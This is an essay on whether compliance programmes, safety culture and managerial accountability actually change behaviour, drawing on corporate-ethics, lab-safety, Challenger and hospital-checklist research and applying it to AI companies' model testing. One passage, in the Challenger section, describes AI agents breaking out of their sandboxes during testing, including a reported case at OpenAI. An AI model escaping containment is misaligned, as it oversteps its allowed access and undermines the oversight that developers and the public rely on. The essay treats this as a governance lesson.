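For decades, large companies have had compliance programmes, which are the rules, staff and checks meant to keep employees within the law. Researchers have studied whether these programmes change what employees do or only how the company looks. This is hard to measure because people hide their offences.

### What a programme contains and why companies want one

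The company lists what it forbids in a written code and explains the code to staff in training. A senior officer oversees the programme. Staff can report violations on a hotline without fear of reprisal, auditors look for violations that nobody has reported, and managers discipline people who break the code.

Most American programmes contain these parts because the US Sentencing Commission listed them in its 1991 guidelines for punishing organisations. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) traces the list to a mid-1980s scandal in which a whistleblower exposed fraud and kickbacks among military contractors. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to fend off regulators. The commission's early drafts gave companies no credit for such programmes, but business groups lobbied hard for credit and the final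 version included it.

An effective compliance programme can greatly reduce a company's fine. A court sets a base fine, usually the illegal gain or the loss to victims, and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five points. It rises if, for instance, senior managers took part in the crime, and falls by three if the company had an effective programme. A score of five means a multiplier between 1 and 2, and a score of two means one between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, an effective programme would reduce the final fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

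Courts gave this discount to only two organisations between 1994 and 2001, which Krawiec attributes to the kind of organisation that gets convicted. But the guidelines also influenced companies that never went to court. In a survey of ethics officers in 2000, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Environmental and health regulators copied the idea and offered lower penalties to companies with compliance programmes.

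### The case that programmes are for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known sceptical argument by studying anti-discrimination law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not specify how employers had to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, grievance procedures and special offices, and employers copied one another. In Edelman's account, judges came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called such law "endogenous", meaning the organisations it governs help decide what it requires.

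Some court decisions fit this account. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency in a harassment case because the agency had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company did not know about the harassment because its policy named other channels for complaints.

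Krawiec discusses both cases and extends the argument to other kinds of corporate misconduct. After an offence, a judge can easily confirm that a company has a code and a hotline, but not that they prevented anything. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the visible parts of a programme and reduce its penalty without changing its conduct. Honest companies have to buy the same parts, because a court may treat them harshly if they have none. The lawyers and consultants who sell programmes benefit from making them sound indispensable. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want their staff to obey the law, but objects to courts rewarding compliance structures without evidence that they work.

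The sceptical case is weakest where it suggests that executives choose empty programmes on purpose. Dobbin and Kalev (2017) point out in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial* that executives would have to know which programmes are empty, and even committed advocates of equality do not. Women in senior management, for example, promote diversity training, which seldom works, and neglect mentoring, which often does. Civil rights lawyers negotiating settlements also ask for ineffective measures. Companies adopt practices because they sound plausible and leading firms already use them.

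AI developers read and imitate one another's safety frameworks, so even if they all sincerely adopt the same kind of launch review, that is little evidence that such reviews work.

### Comparing programmes with records of lawbreaking

More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code by the time Krawiec reviewed the evidence. Many studies found that codes had no significant effect on behaviour. Others found an effect, but often by asking people whether they thought codes mattered or how they would act in a hypothetical dilemma. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies and concluded that codes changed behaviour only on "very rare occasions". Some had never looked at their company's code.

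A code of conduct without training, audits or discipline is a weak measure, so studies of whole programmes are a fairer test. Krawiec found only three large studies that compared whole programmes with official records of lawbreaking, and none showed that programmes deterred it. In the earliest, M. Cash Mathews examined the actions that four federal regulators took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between violations and either the corporations' codes or the means of enforcing them.

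The most recent of the three studies concerned workplace safety, which makes it the most relevant to AI. Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' programmes with their violations of US workplace safety rules over time. The programmes did not reduce violations, and companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies use a programme to hide managers' involvement or to limit the company's liability.

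The violations may instead have come first, since a company that inspectors have caught several times has good reason to strengthen its programme. Official records also depend on where inspectors go and what they look for, and a company whose staff report hazards freely might attract more inspections.

McKendall and colleagues tested every recommended element except appointing a specific person to be responsible for the programme. Supporters of organisational responsibility would expect that element to matter a great deal, and the diversity studies suggest that other measures work better when somebody is in charge. The study is therefore good evidence against codes, training and hotlines as a package, but it doesn't show whether making someone responsible for them would help.

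### Asking employees what they have seen

Surveys of employees have found more favourable results. Kaptein (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs*, used answers from about 5,000 people working for American organisations. They reported less unethical behaviour where the employer had an ethics programme, and less still where the programme had more of the nine components Kaptein examined. Screening people before hiring them was the only component with no link to behaviour.

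Kaptein also found that monitoring and auditing were directly related to better behaviour, as were policies for investigating and correcting misconduct. An ethics officer, a hotline and incentive policies were related to it only indirectly, and Kaptein recommends adding them later. Ethics officers may improve conduct by making sure that others carry out the audits and investigations, which would explain their indirect link. If so, an AI company that appoints a head of safety but runs no audits should expect little from the appointment.

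This survey's evidence is weaker because the same people described both the programme and the misconduct. Someone who likes their employer may notice more of the programme and less of the misconduct. Well-managed companies may also have both better programmes and better conduct, without one causing the other.

The same problem affects an often-quoted comparison from the Ethics Research Center (2015), an American organisation that promotes ethics programmes. In large companies, 33% of employees had seen misconduct where the programme was effective, compared with 62% where it was not. If a programme counts as effective partly because staff trust it, some of this difference follows almost by definition.

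*The Ethics of Organizations* (Kaptein, 2010) reports surveys of 12,196 American managers and employees in 1999, 2004 and 2008. Between 2004 and 2008, ethics programmes expanded and unethical behaviour declined, but the ethical culture of organisations did not improve significantly. This fits James Reason's view that managers can change people's practices without first changing their values. However, American companies were also adjusting to tougher financial reporting laws passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, so the programmes may not have caused the decline in unethical behaviour.

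The surveys and enforcement records may be consistent with each other. Programmes may reduce everyday misconduct, such as lying to customers or falsifying expenses, but do less about violations that managers know about and profit from. A late safety test is closer to the second kind, because the executive who decides whether to launch usually benefits from launching.

### Why some programmes stay on paper

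Companies with similar programmes on paper can put very different amounts of effort into them. Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran surveyed 254 of the largest American companies in the 1990s and found that 98% had some kind of ethics code or policy. According to the University of Delaware's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, 137 had made a single officer responsible for ethics, but more than half of those officers spent 10% or less of their time on it, and only 19 spent more than 90%. About half of the companies had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines received no more than one call a month for every 10,000 employees. In 46% of the companies, the chief executive wrote to all staff about ethics only once a year.

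Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, used survey and archive data to study why companies adopt different kinds of compliance programme. They distinguished programmes built into a company's ordinary decisions from those it can easily keep separate. Counting ethical conduct in promotions would be an example of the first kind, and posting a code on a website an example of the second. Outside pressure mainly encouraged the second kind, whereas commitment from top managers encouraged both. The study measured the type of programme but not misconduct, so it does not show whether companies that took the work seriously broke fewer laws.

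Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen reached a compatible conclusion in 2009 from a survey of almost a thousand large Australian businesses. Businesses with the formal parts of a compliance programme tended to manage competition and consumer law somewhat better in practice. Managers' values and the resources available for compliance also mattered. This study, too, relied on businesses' descriptions of themselves.

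Regulatory pressure may help or hinder self-regulation, depending on its form. In a 2010 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used records of American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to examine which sites kept promises to regulate themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers lower penalties to companies that audit themselves and disclose their own violations. Companies that take up this offer in effect promise to regulate themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records, which regulators most want to change, were less likely to follow through.

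Companies have more reason to check their own chimneys if they expect inspectors to examine them than if they can satisfy the regulator with documents showing that they have a programme. Similarly, the diversity studies found that personnel reforms worked better at federal contractors that might face a government review. For AI, the prospect of an outsider checking which version of a model the staff tested is likely to do more for safety than a duty to publish a testing policy.

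Some companies imitate such inspections internally. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) describes how the chip maker Intel trained its staff in the basic rules of competition law, then searched for evidence against itself as an aggressive regulator would. The chief executive, Andy Grove, and the general counsel, Tom Dunlap, designed the programme. Admirers credited it with keeping Intel out of the kind of litigation Microsoft was then facing. The European Commission still fined Intel more than €1 billion in 2009 over its dealings with computer makers, although courts later overturned much of that decision.

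### How a university got its scientists to follow safety rules

Compliance research mostly concerns companies whose staff follow orders. AI researchers are more like university scientists, who are expensive to replace, often know more about their work than the people who check it, and dislike interruptions. Huising and Silbey (2015), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describe academic laboratories as especially hard to govern because professors have high status, outsiders cannot easily understand the work, and written policy is only loosely connected to daily practice.

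Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, give the closest parallel to getting AI researchers to carry out safety practices. With a team of observers, they spent six years at a large American research university they call Eastern, where staff in more than 500 laboratories worked with radioactive materials, germs and toxic chemicals. For half a century, separate groups of specialists in radiation, biological safety and chemicals had managed these hazards. They knew the laboratories well, advised each scientist case by case and wrote little of it down. Eastern had no record of toxic leaks or spills.

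In 1999 EPA inspectors spent five days at Eastern, a university, and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both the agency and the university regarded all but one as minor. The agency's main complaint was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. One laboratory might be a model of good practice, while another had no accidents but could not show what it did to avoid them. To settle the case, Eastern promised to build a safety management system within five years.

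The system moved responsibility from the specialists to the scientists and their departments. It also created safety coordinators, each covering one department or a few small ones, who inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to fix problems. Most coordinators had worked in laboratories but lacked the specialists' training. The specialists mostly ignored them, expecting the system to pass like earlier management fashions.

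The written rules gave coordinators little help. One item on the official checklist asked whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", without defining "appropriately" or "not in use". City rules required clear corridors, and an inspector had recently ordered everyone out of a building until he was satisfied with its corridors. But laboratories kept freezers and experiments there because they lacked space. When a coordinator asked how much clearance a corridor needed, the safety specialist replied that it depended on the corridor. Coordinators lost credibility with scientists each time they could not answer a question.

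An AI company could easily write a checklist like this. If staff had to confirm that they had "adequately tested" a model, an engineer with a late result would not know from that wording whether testing an unfinished version counts.

Senior staff invited the coordinators to a weekly meeting to support one another and complain about difficult scientists. Within half an hour the coordinators were using it to solve problems, such as which liquids scientists could pour down the sink. They had heard conflicting advice about blood, bleach and formaldehyde, so they asked everyone who might know, including scientists, building staff, people at other universities and a coordinator's spouse. They settled on soaking blood in a 10% bleach solution for 20 minutes.

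The coordinators then noticed that some scientists were pouring chemicals into small drains inside their fume hoods. The scientists thought equipment in the basement purified the waste, a belief one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". A coordinator with a contact in the buildings department traced the pipes. One old building had once had its own treatment plant, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Over forty years, renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who had learned to pour acid away safely in one building had carried the habit to others and taught it to their students.

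The coordinators decided they needed one simple rule. A sticker above the sinks now lists 11 categories of liquid that may go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste than necessary. The coordinators agreed that the rule was imperfect but thought more people would follow it. They could still allow exceptions where a laboratory had working equipment.

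Huising and Silbey found that the coordinators compared problems with one another, asked anyone who might know regardless of rank or department, combined conflicting accounts into one picture, and settled on a workable rule that came close to the regulations without matching them exactly. In the seventh year the EPA returned, found the university compliant and lifted its order. It acknowledged that laboratories still sometimes broke rules, but was satisfied that the university now had a way to find out and respond.

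Individuals mattered, since some coordinators were much more active than others, and a few never joined in and left within months. But they all held an unusual post, and Huising and Silbey think three conditions made the work possible. The coordinators knew that outside inspectors would return. They had spare time, because their only fixed duties were two inspections of each laboratory a year, an annual meeting with laboratory representatives and a monthly meeting with the central safety office. Their superiors also left them free to decide how to do the job and to argue with the head of the safety office.

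The study covered one successful university and no comparable one without these conditions, so it cannot show that they are necessary. They were not sufficient either, since the coordinators who stayed on the margins worked under them too. The study did not show that accidents fell, because there had been no serious ones to begin with. It did show how a university whose staff could not say who was responsible became one whose staff could find and correct mistakes.

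An AI company could put a coordinator in each training team, with a background in model development and enough spare time to find out how staff actually run the tests. The coordinator might discover that two teams mean different things by "the final model", much as scientists in different buildings at Eastern had different ideas about the drains. But the coordinators at Eastern could find answers in old building plans or by asking a plumber, whereas nobody may know which test score means that a model is dangerous. The Eastern coordinators also had seven years to earn the scientists' trust and never had to delay a product launch, so the same kind of persuasion may fail in the last week before a release.

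A coordinator's attitude to regulators may also matter. In research at several sites, Silbey and colleagues found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their contact with it was. If an AI company let only its lawyers talk to inspectors, its safety staff would have little chance to see the inspectors as allies.

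### Making executives pay

A coordinator who can persuade a scientist to bottle chemicals has little influence over a chief executive. In a paper on executive ethics, RAND (2013) noted that top executives knew of, or took part in, a high proportion of corporate frauds, and asked why compliance programmes so often fall short with them. Governments have tried to influence executives through personal liability and pay.

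The most ambitious attempt to make individual managers responsible is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers could escape blame by saying they had not known or that a committee had decided. Dennis Thompson had described this as the problem of many hands. Regulators must now approve each senior manager, whose responsibilities are set out in writing. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped a plan to make managers prove they had taken such steps, so the regulator must prove that the manager did not.

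The bank TSB's move of its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018 closely resembles a rushed AI launch. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks, and regulators fined the bank almost £49 million. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready to run the platform. In a separate case in 2018, regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

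Such cases are rare, and it is hard to tell whether the regime has improved conduct. When the Bank of England's regulator evaluated it in 2020, most of the firms surveyed said that it had improved behaviour, but the regulator supervises those firms, which may have influenced their answers. The regime began for all British banks on the same day, so researchers have no British banks outside it to use for comparison. It clearly did change paperwork, since each bank now has a map showing who is responsible for what. The inspectors at Eastern had complained that the university had no such map. Companies found the paperwork heavy, and in July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime.

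American policy relies more on the company to find and punish the individuals. Gruenstein's *Corporate Compliance Programs* lists five Justice Department memoranda on the subject, along with the department's guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors who follow the guidance ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. These questions address Krawiec's complaint that officials reward programmes for existing, but they work only if prosecutors can recognise a good answer after the offence. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division gave companies more to gain by promising not to prosecute those that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right, unless there are aggravating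 circumstances.

The department has also used pay to encourage compliance. Under a three-year pilot that began in March 2023, companies that settled criminal cases had to include compliance in their bonus systems, and they could deduct from the fine any pay they recovered from the staff involved. The chemicals company Albemarle withheld about $763,000 in bonuses during a bribery investigation and received the same amount off its penalty. That was less than 0.4% of its total settlement of more than $218 million. Since the sum could hardly matter to the company, the policy was presumably meant to influence the people who might lose a bonus.

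Evidence on whether recovering pay changes conduct comes mainly from accounting research. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives were not at fault. Many companies had adopted such rules voluntarily before that. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that these companies had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. In a later study, they found that managers had partly switched to raising reported profits in ways the rules did not cover, such as cutting research spending.

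If an AI company took back bonuses whenever a model shipped without a test result, executives might respond similarly by settling for a quick test. The company would need somebody outside the product team to judge whether the test was good enough.

Personal liability may also lead executives to collect reassuring reports that nobody examines closely. The regulator fined Abarca for not getting enough assurance, which suggests a way to limit this. An AI company that wants an executive's signature to be more than a formality could require the executive to record what evidence they read and what was missing.

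### How an outsider could tell

An AI company's safety framework, organisation chart and training records reveal almost nothing about its practice, since companies with empty programmes have all of these. Spending is also a poor guide. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* puts the average spending of multinational companies on compliance at $3.5 million a year, but argues that most programmes will never deliver the protection that companies expect.

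The time people spend on the work is a better sign of whether a safety post is real. A visitor to an AI company could ask what share of the week the person responsible for pre-release tests spends on them, and how many other people work on them. If the share is 10%, as it was for more than half of the ethics officers in the 1990s survey, the post probably exists mainly on paper. The visitor could then ask when the company last delayed or changed a launch because of a test result. A company that has never done so may have had only safe models, but that becomes less likely the more launches it has had.

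Next, the visitor could choose one released model, without warning, and trace how it was tested. The records should show which version the staff tested, when the result arrived, who read it and who could have stopped the launch. The visitor should choose the model because a company that knows which launch an outsider will examine can tidy its records.

Senior managers may not know how safety work gets done. At Eastern, administrators credited the best coordinators' success to personal talent and did not notice the weekly collaboration behind it. Managers can overlook failures as easily, so the visitor should also ask several engineers, separately, what they would do if a test were going to finish two days after the launch. The structure is probably working if they name the same person and can describe what happened last time, and probably not if each gives a different answer or refers the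 visitor to the policy.

The number of internal reports is harder to interpret. If almost nobody calls a hotline, little may be going wrong, or staff may not trust it. A rise in calls after a company improves its programme may be a good sign. The visitor can learn more by checking what the company did about each of ten reports.

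## What studies of safety culture found

Two AI companies can each have a safety officer, the same testing rules and equally well-trained engineers, yet respond differently when a test runs late. At one, the engineer reports the delay within the hour, while at the other, staff have learned that raising such problems annoys people. People in hazardous industries call this a difference in safety culture. Safety culture could be a third answer to the question of who should be responsible, alongside individual researchers and the organisation. It could also result from the other two, if staff form their beliefs about safety mainly by watching what their managers do.

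### Where the term came from

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union exploded during a test. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. An expert panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, found this plausible. In its report on the meeting, the panel coined the term "safety culture" for what it thought the plant had lacked.

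The panel revised much of this account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Some of the operators' supposed violations, such as running the reactor at very low power, had broken no rule. The reactor also had a design fault. If operators had pulled the control rods all the way out, an emergency shutdown could briefly strengthen the reaction in the lower part of the core before weakening it. Staff at another plant had discovered this in 1983. The chief engineering organisation then said it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. The instruments that showed how much control the operators had left were about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update.

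The panel still faulted the operators. The test procedure called for a power of 700 megawatts, and when they could not reach it, they improvised and went ahead at 200. Kroll and colleagues add that the plant had delayed the test until late at night so that it could keep supplying factories that had quotas to meet, and that the late shift did not recognise the danger. An AI tester who tests an earlier version of a model because they cannot get the finished one in time is improvising similarly.

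The panel's definition, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), covers both organisations and individuals. Managers provide a framework that includes clear lines of authority, an independent unit that monitors safety, and enough staff that nobody has to rush. Individuals have to respond with a questioning attitude, because good practices are not enough if applied "mechanically". The foreword to a later IAEA guide, *INSAG-15* (2002), says the workforce's commitment is as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

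Culture defined this way includes both of the other answers, so it does not compete with them. This makes the term useful for describing an organisation but hard to test. The panel concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, and an investigator could probably say something similar after almost any large accident. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system.

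### How NASA learned to accept a risk

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas through. A presidential commission found that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had objected to launching in the cold. It concluded that NASA managers, under schedule pressure, had gone ahead anyway and broken the agency's rules on reporting such disputes.

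The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that more than a year into her research, she learned from the documents that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, after serious seal damage in 1985, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each of the year's remaining flights. The commission concluded that the manager had ignored a ban, but at NASA a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place.

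Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, and traced it back through almost ten years of decisions. Engineers had not expected the seals to suffer any damage. When damage appeared, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and recommended flying. Each successful flight became a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The decisions did not seem reckless to the people involved, because most flights came back with no damage, each case seemed to have its own cause, and everyone expected a new kind of spacecraft to have faults. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had produced the earlier risk assessments themselves, and managers had not forced those judgements on them.

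NASA also had the sort of structure that supporters of organisational responsibility recommend. Before every launch, it reviewed the risk assessments at four levels and assigned people from outside each team to find flaws in them. But these reviewers depended on what the booster team told them. Arguments that lasted all day at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the highest. The outside safety inspectors were independent, but they visited infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious.

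*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes the evening before the Challenger launch, when thirty-four people at three sites discussed the forecast of cold weather by telephone. The contractor's engineers wanted to stop the launch and had rushed to finish their charts before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin. NASA managers found errors in the charts and harshly criticised the argument. The contractor's team left the line to talk privately, and its managers reversed the engineers' recommendation. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites did not know this, and the engineers did not know that those people expected the launch to be stopped. The one person who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call, in keeping with NASA's customs about who could speak. After the accident, two investigators plotted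 booster damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear link, using data that the engineers had that night but that nobody had thought to plot.

The case fits neither view of responsibility well. The engineers cared about safety and objected, but they had also helped make the damage seem normal. The reviews were genuine, but the reviewers had adopted the engineers' judgement. Vaughan considers ethics training, punishment and forced resignation appropriate but incomplete, because they leave in place the conditions that shaped the decision. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 after coming to accept another kind of damage as normal.

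Other accounts place more blame on the managers. Allan McDonald, the contractor's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch and later wrote a book about the pressure behind it. Normalised deviance is also easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same severity rating as the boosters. Engineers routinely wrote "acceptable risk" about parts that never caused an accident, and a manager who stopped the programme over every such judgement would never have launched a shuttle.

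AI developers have the same difficulty, since nobody expects a new model to behave perfectly. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its sandbox during a test, staff find that it did no harm, and the work continues. That decision sets a precedent for the next escape. OpenAI had caught agents breaking out of their confinement before the attack on Hugging Face, though the public record does not show whether its staff had come to regard this as normal. A company can guard against this by writing down in advance which results will stop the work, and then counting how often it relaxes those limits. Relaxing them three times in a year would be a warning, even if there was a good reason each time.

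### Measuring safety climate

Shared beliefs are hard to observe, so psychologists usually measure safety climate, which is workers' shared perception of how much their managers value safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first well-known questionnaire in 1980, after giving its 40 items to workers in 20 Israeli factories. Workers at the same factory tended to agree with one another, and inspectors considered safety programmes more effective at factories with higher scores. Workers' views of their managers' attitudes to safety were among the most important parts of the score.

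Later questionnaires often ask about a worker's own supervisor, for instance whether the supervisor overlooks safety rules when work falls behind. Researchers check that members of a team broadly agree, then average their answers. The supervisor matters because top managers write the policies but the managers of each work group put them into practice (Payne and colleagues, 2010, *Leading and lagging*). *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that the safety climate of the whole organisation affected workers' behaviour entirely through the safety climate of their own group. Groups within one company differed because supervisors had some discretion.

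Many studies have compared climate scores with safety records, usually reporting a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. Safe behaviour correlated most strongly with workers' safety knowledge and their motivation to work safely, at about 0.6, followed by climate at about 0.5. Accidents and injuries correlated most strongly with the climate of the work group, at about −0.39. Squaring that figure suggests that differences in climate are associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups.

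These figures partly support both views. Supporters of individual responsibility would expect knowledge and motivation to matter, since both belong to individuals. But in Christian and colleagues' model, which the combined data supported, a good climate is one source of people's knowledge and motivation.

In *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, Beus, Dhanani and McCord found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, but that perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the variation in behaviour that personality and climate together explained. Hiring careful people would therefore probably help an AI company, but giving them managers who visibly want tests finished would probably help more.

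These studies do not prove that a good climate prevents accidents. They share the weaknesses of the surveys of ethics programmes. Also, if researchers survey a factory once and compare the answers with its past injuries, the injuries may have caused the poor climate, because workers who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their managers.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) compared studies that measured safety climate before injuries with studies that measured injuries first. Injuries predicted a company's later climate (a correlation of about −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries (about −0.24). Climate therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in later injuries. That correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so a climate survey probably goes out of date. Workers' belief that their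 managers were committed to safety was the part of climate that best predicted injuries.

### Changing what supervisors do

Experiments give better evidence of cause, because researchers can change one thing and see what follows. In a study published in 2002, Zohar tried to change the safety climate through supervisors, without training the workers. Researchers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor, and each week told the supervisor how often safety had come up. The supervisor's own manager received the same figures. Unlike those in the comparison groups, supervisors who got this feedback began to talk about safety more often. Their workers then had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often, and climate scores rose.

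Zohar and Tal Polachek followed this with a randomised trial in 2014. Supervisors in one group received two individual feedback sessions on how well they combined safety and productivity when talking to their workers. Eight weeks after the programme ended, their teams' climate scores and independent safety audit results had improved, while the other group's had not changed. The trial was short and did not show that serious accidents fell, and both studies came from the same researcher's programme. Still, they are the best reason to think that managers partly shape climate and can change it on purpose.

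An engineer at an AI company probably learns more from how the team leader reacted to the last late test than from the company's safety policy. The company could copy Zohar's method by asking engineers every few weeks what their leader last said about a safety test and giving the leader their answers.

### Two checklists

Hospitals are a useful comparison because similar practices seem to have worked in one place and not in another. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) tried to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff in 103 intensive care units followed five steps, including washing their hands, cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Within three months, the infection rate in the median unit fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. The average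 rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months.

The Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which staff use to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. An earlier study of eight hospitals in different countries found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

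The checklist was only one part of the Michigan programme. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit. Staff kept the equipment together on one cart so that nobody had to search for it. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and each unit regularly saw its own infection rate. In 2011 Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who included Pronovost, tried to explain the results. They thought that units had joined partly because others were joining, and that staff at different hospitals formed a network whose members expected effort from one another. The programme's leaders persuaded staff that they could solve the problem of infections, which many had seen as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Infection figures put pressure on units that lagged, and the leaders were prepared to be tough when persuasion failed.

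In Ontario, by contrast, a hospital could comply by filling in a form. If a nurse ticked the boxes while the surgeon was already starting, the hospital reported the same compliance as if the whole team had stopped to talk. Urbach's study could not show how often this happened, but it would explain why nearly complete use of the checklist had so little effect.

Other differences may also explain the contrast. Catheter infections have a few well-known causes, while patients die after surgery for many reasons that no checklist covers. Ontario's hospitals had only three months to improve before the comparison ended. The Michigan study had no comparison group, so a general improvement in infection control may explain some of its results. When Julian Bion and colleagues introduced a similar programme in stages in English hospitals, infections in adult units fell by about 60%, but they were also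 falling in units that had not yet started the programme.

A release checklist at an AI company is likely to work as Ontario's did unless somebody on the team can stop the launch over a missing step. Even then, the company may never find out whether a test prevented anything, whereas the Michigan units knew within months whether their steps were reducing infections.

### Coaching workers or removing the hazard

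Behaviour-based safety is the best-known attempt to prevent accidents through individual workers. *Behavioral Safety Interventions* (Cooper, 2009) describes a common version, in which a trained observer asks a colleague for permission to watch them work and then discusses with them what was safe and what was not. Thomas Krause and colleagues reported in 1999 that injuries at 73 sites using such a programme fell by an average of 26% in the first year and 69% by the fifth. But Krause's company sold the programme, the sites had chosen to buy it, and fewer of them had data for the later years.

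Trade unions have objected that such programmes blame workers for dangers that managers created. Safety engineers have a related objection based on the hierarchy of controls, which ranks ways to deal with a hazard. The best is to remove it, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. Physical barriers come next, followed by rules and training, then protective equipment. The top measures rank highest because they work even when people are tired, rushed or careless.

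Protective frames on Swedish tractors are a good example of a safeguard that protects bad drivers as well as good ones. Farmers used to die when tractors rolled over and crushed them. In 1959 Sweden began to require the frames on new tractors, and it later required them on old ones too. Deaths from rollovers fell from about 12 per 100,000 tractors in 1957 to 0.2 in 1990, though safer driving may have contributed.

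Part of the dispute is about how to count causes. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, estimated in 1931 that workers' unsafe acts caused 88% of accidents, and advocates of behavioural programmes long repeated the figure. But James Reason's work on latent conditions suggests that an unsafe act can be the last step in an accident that a different machine would have prevented. Supporters of coaching can reply that nobody can remove every hazard, and that observers who talk to workers often discover dangers that managers can then fix. The two approaches can be combined. A 2022 review of accident prevention by Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence for engineering controls, and good results from programmes that combined several kinds of measure, especially when they included engineering controls.

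A developer testing whether an AI agent can hack would remove the hazard by running the test on computers with no internet connection. The next best option would be a barrier, such as a sandbox, followed by training engineers to watch for trouble and, last, warning users. The ranking has a limit here because the dangerous ability is often also the useful one. A model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. When a developer cannot remove the hazard without removing the product, it has to rely more on barriers, rules and people.

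### Bonuses for having no accidents

Some employers pay workers a bonus, or enter them in a prize draw, if nobody reports an injury for a month or a year, which risks encouraging workers to hide injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses went unreported. The report's explanations included fear of discipline and of losing a bonus. Of the occupational health staff the GAO surveyed, 53% said that company officials had pressured them to play down injuries or illnesses.

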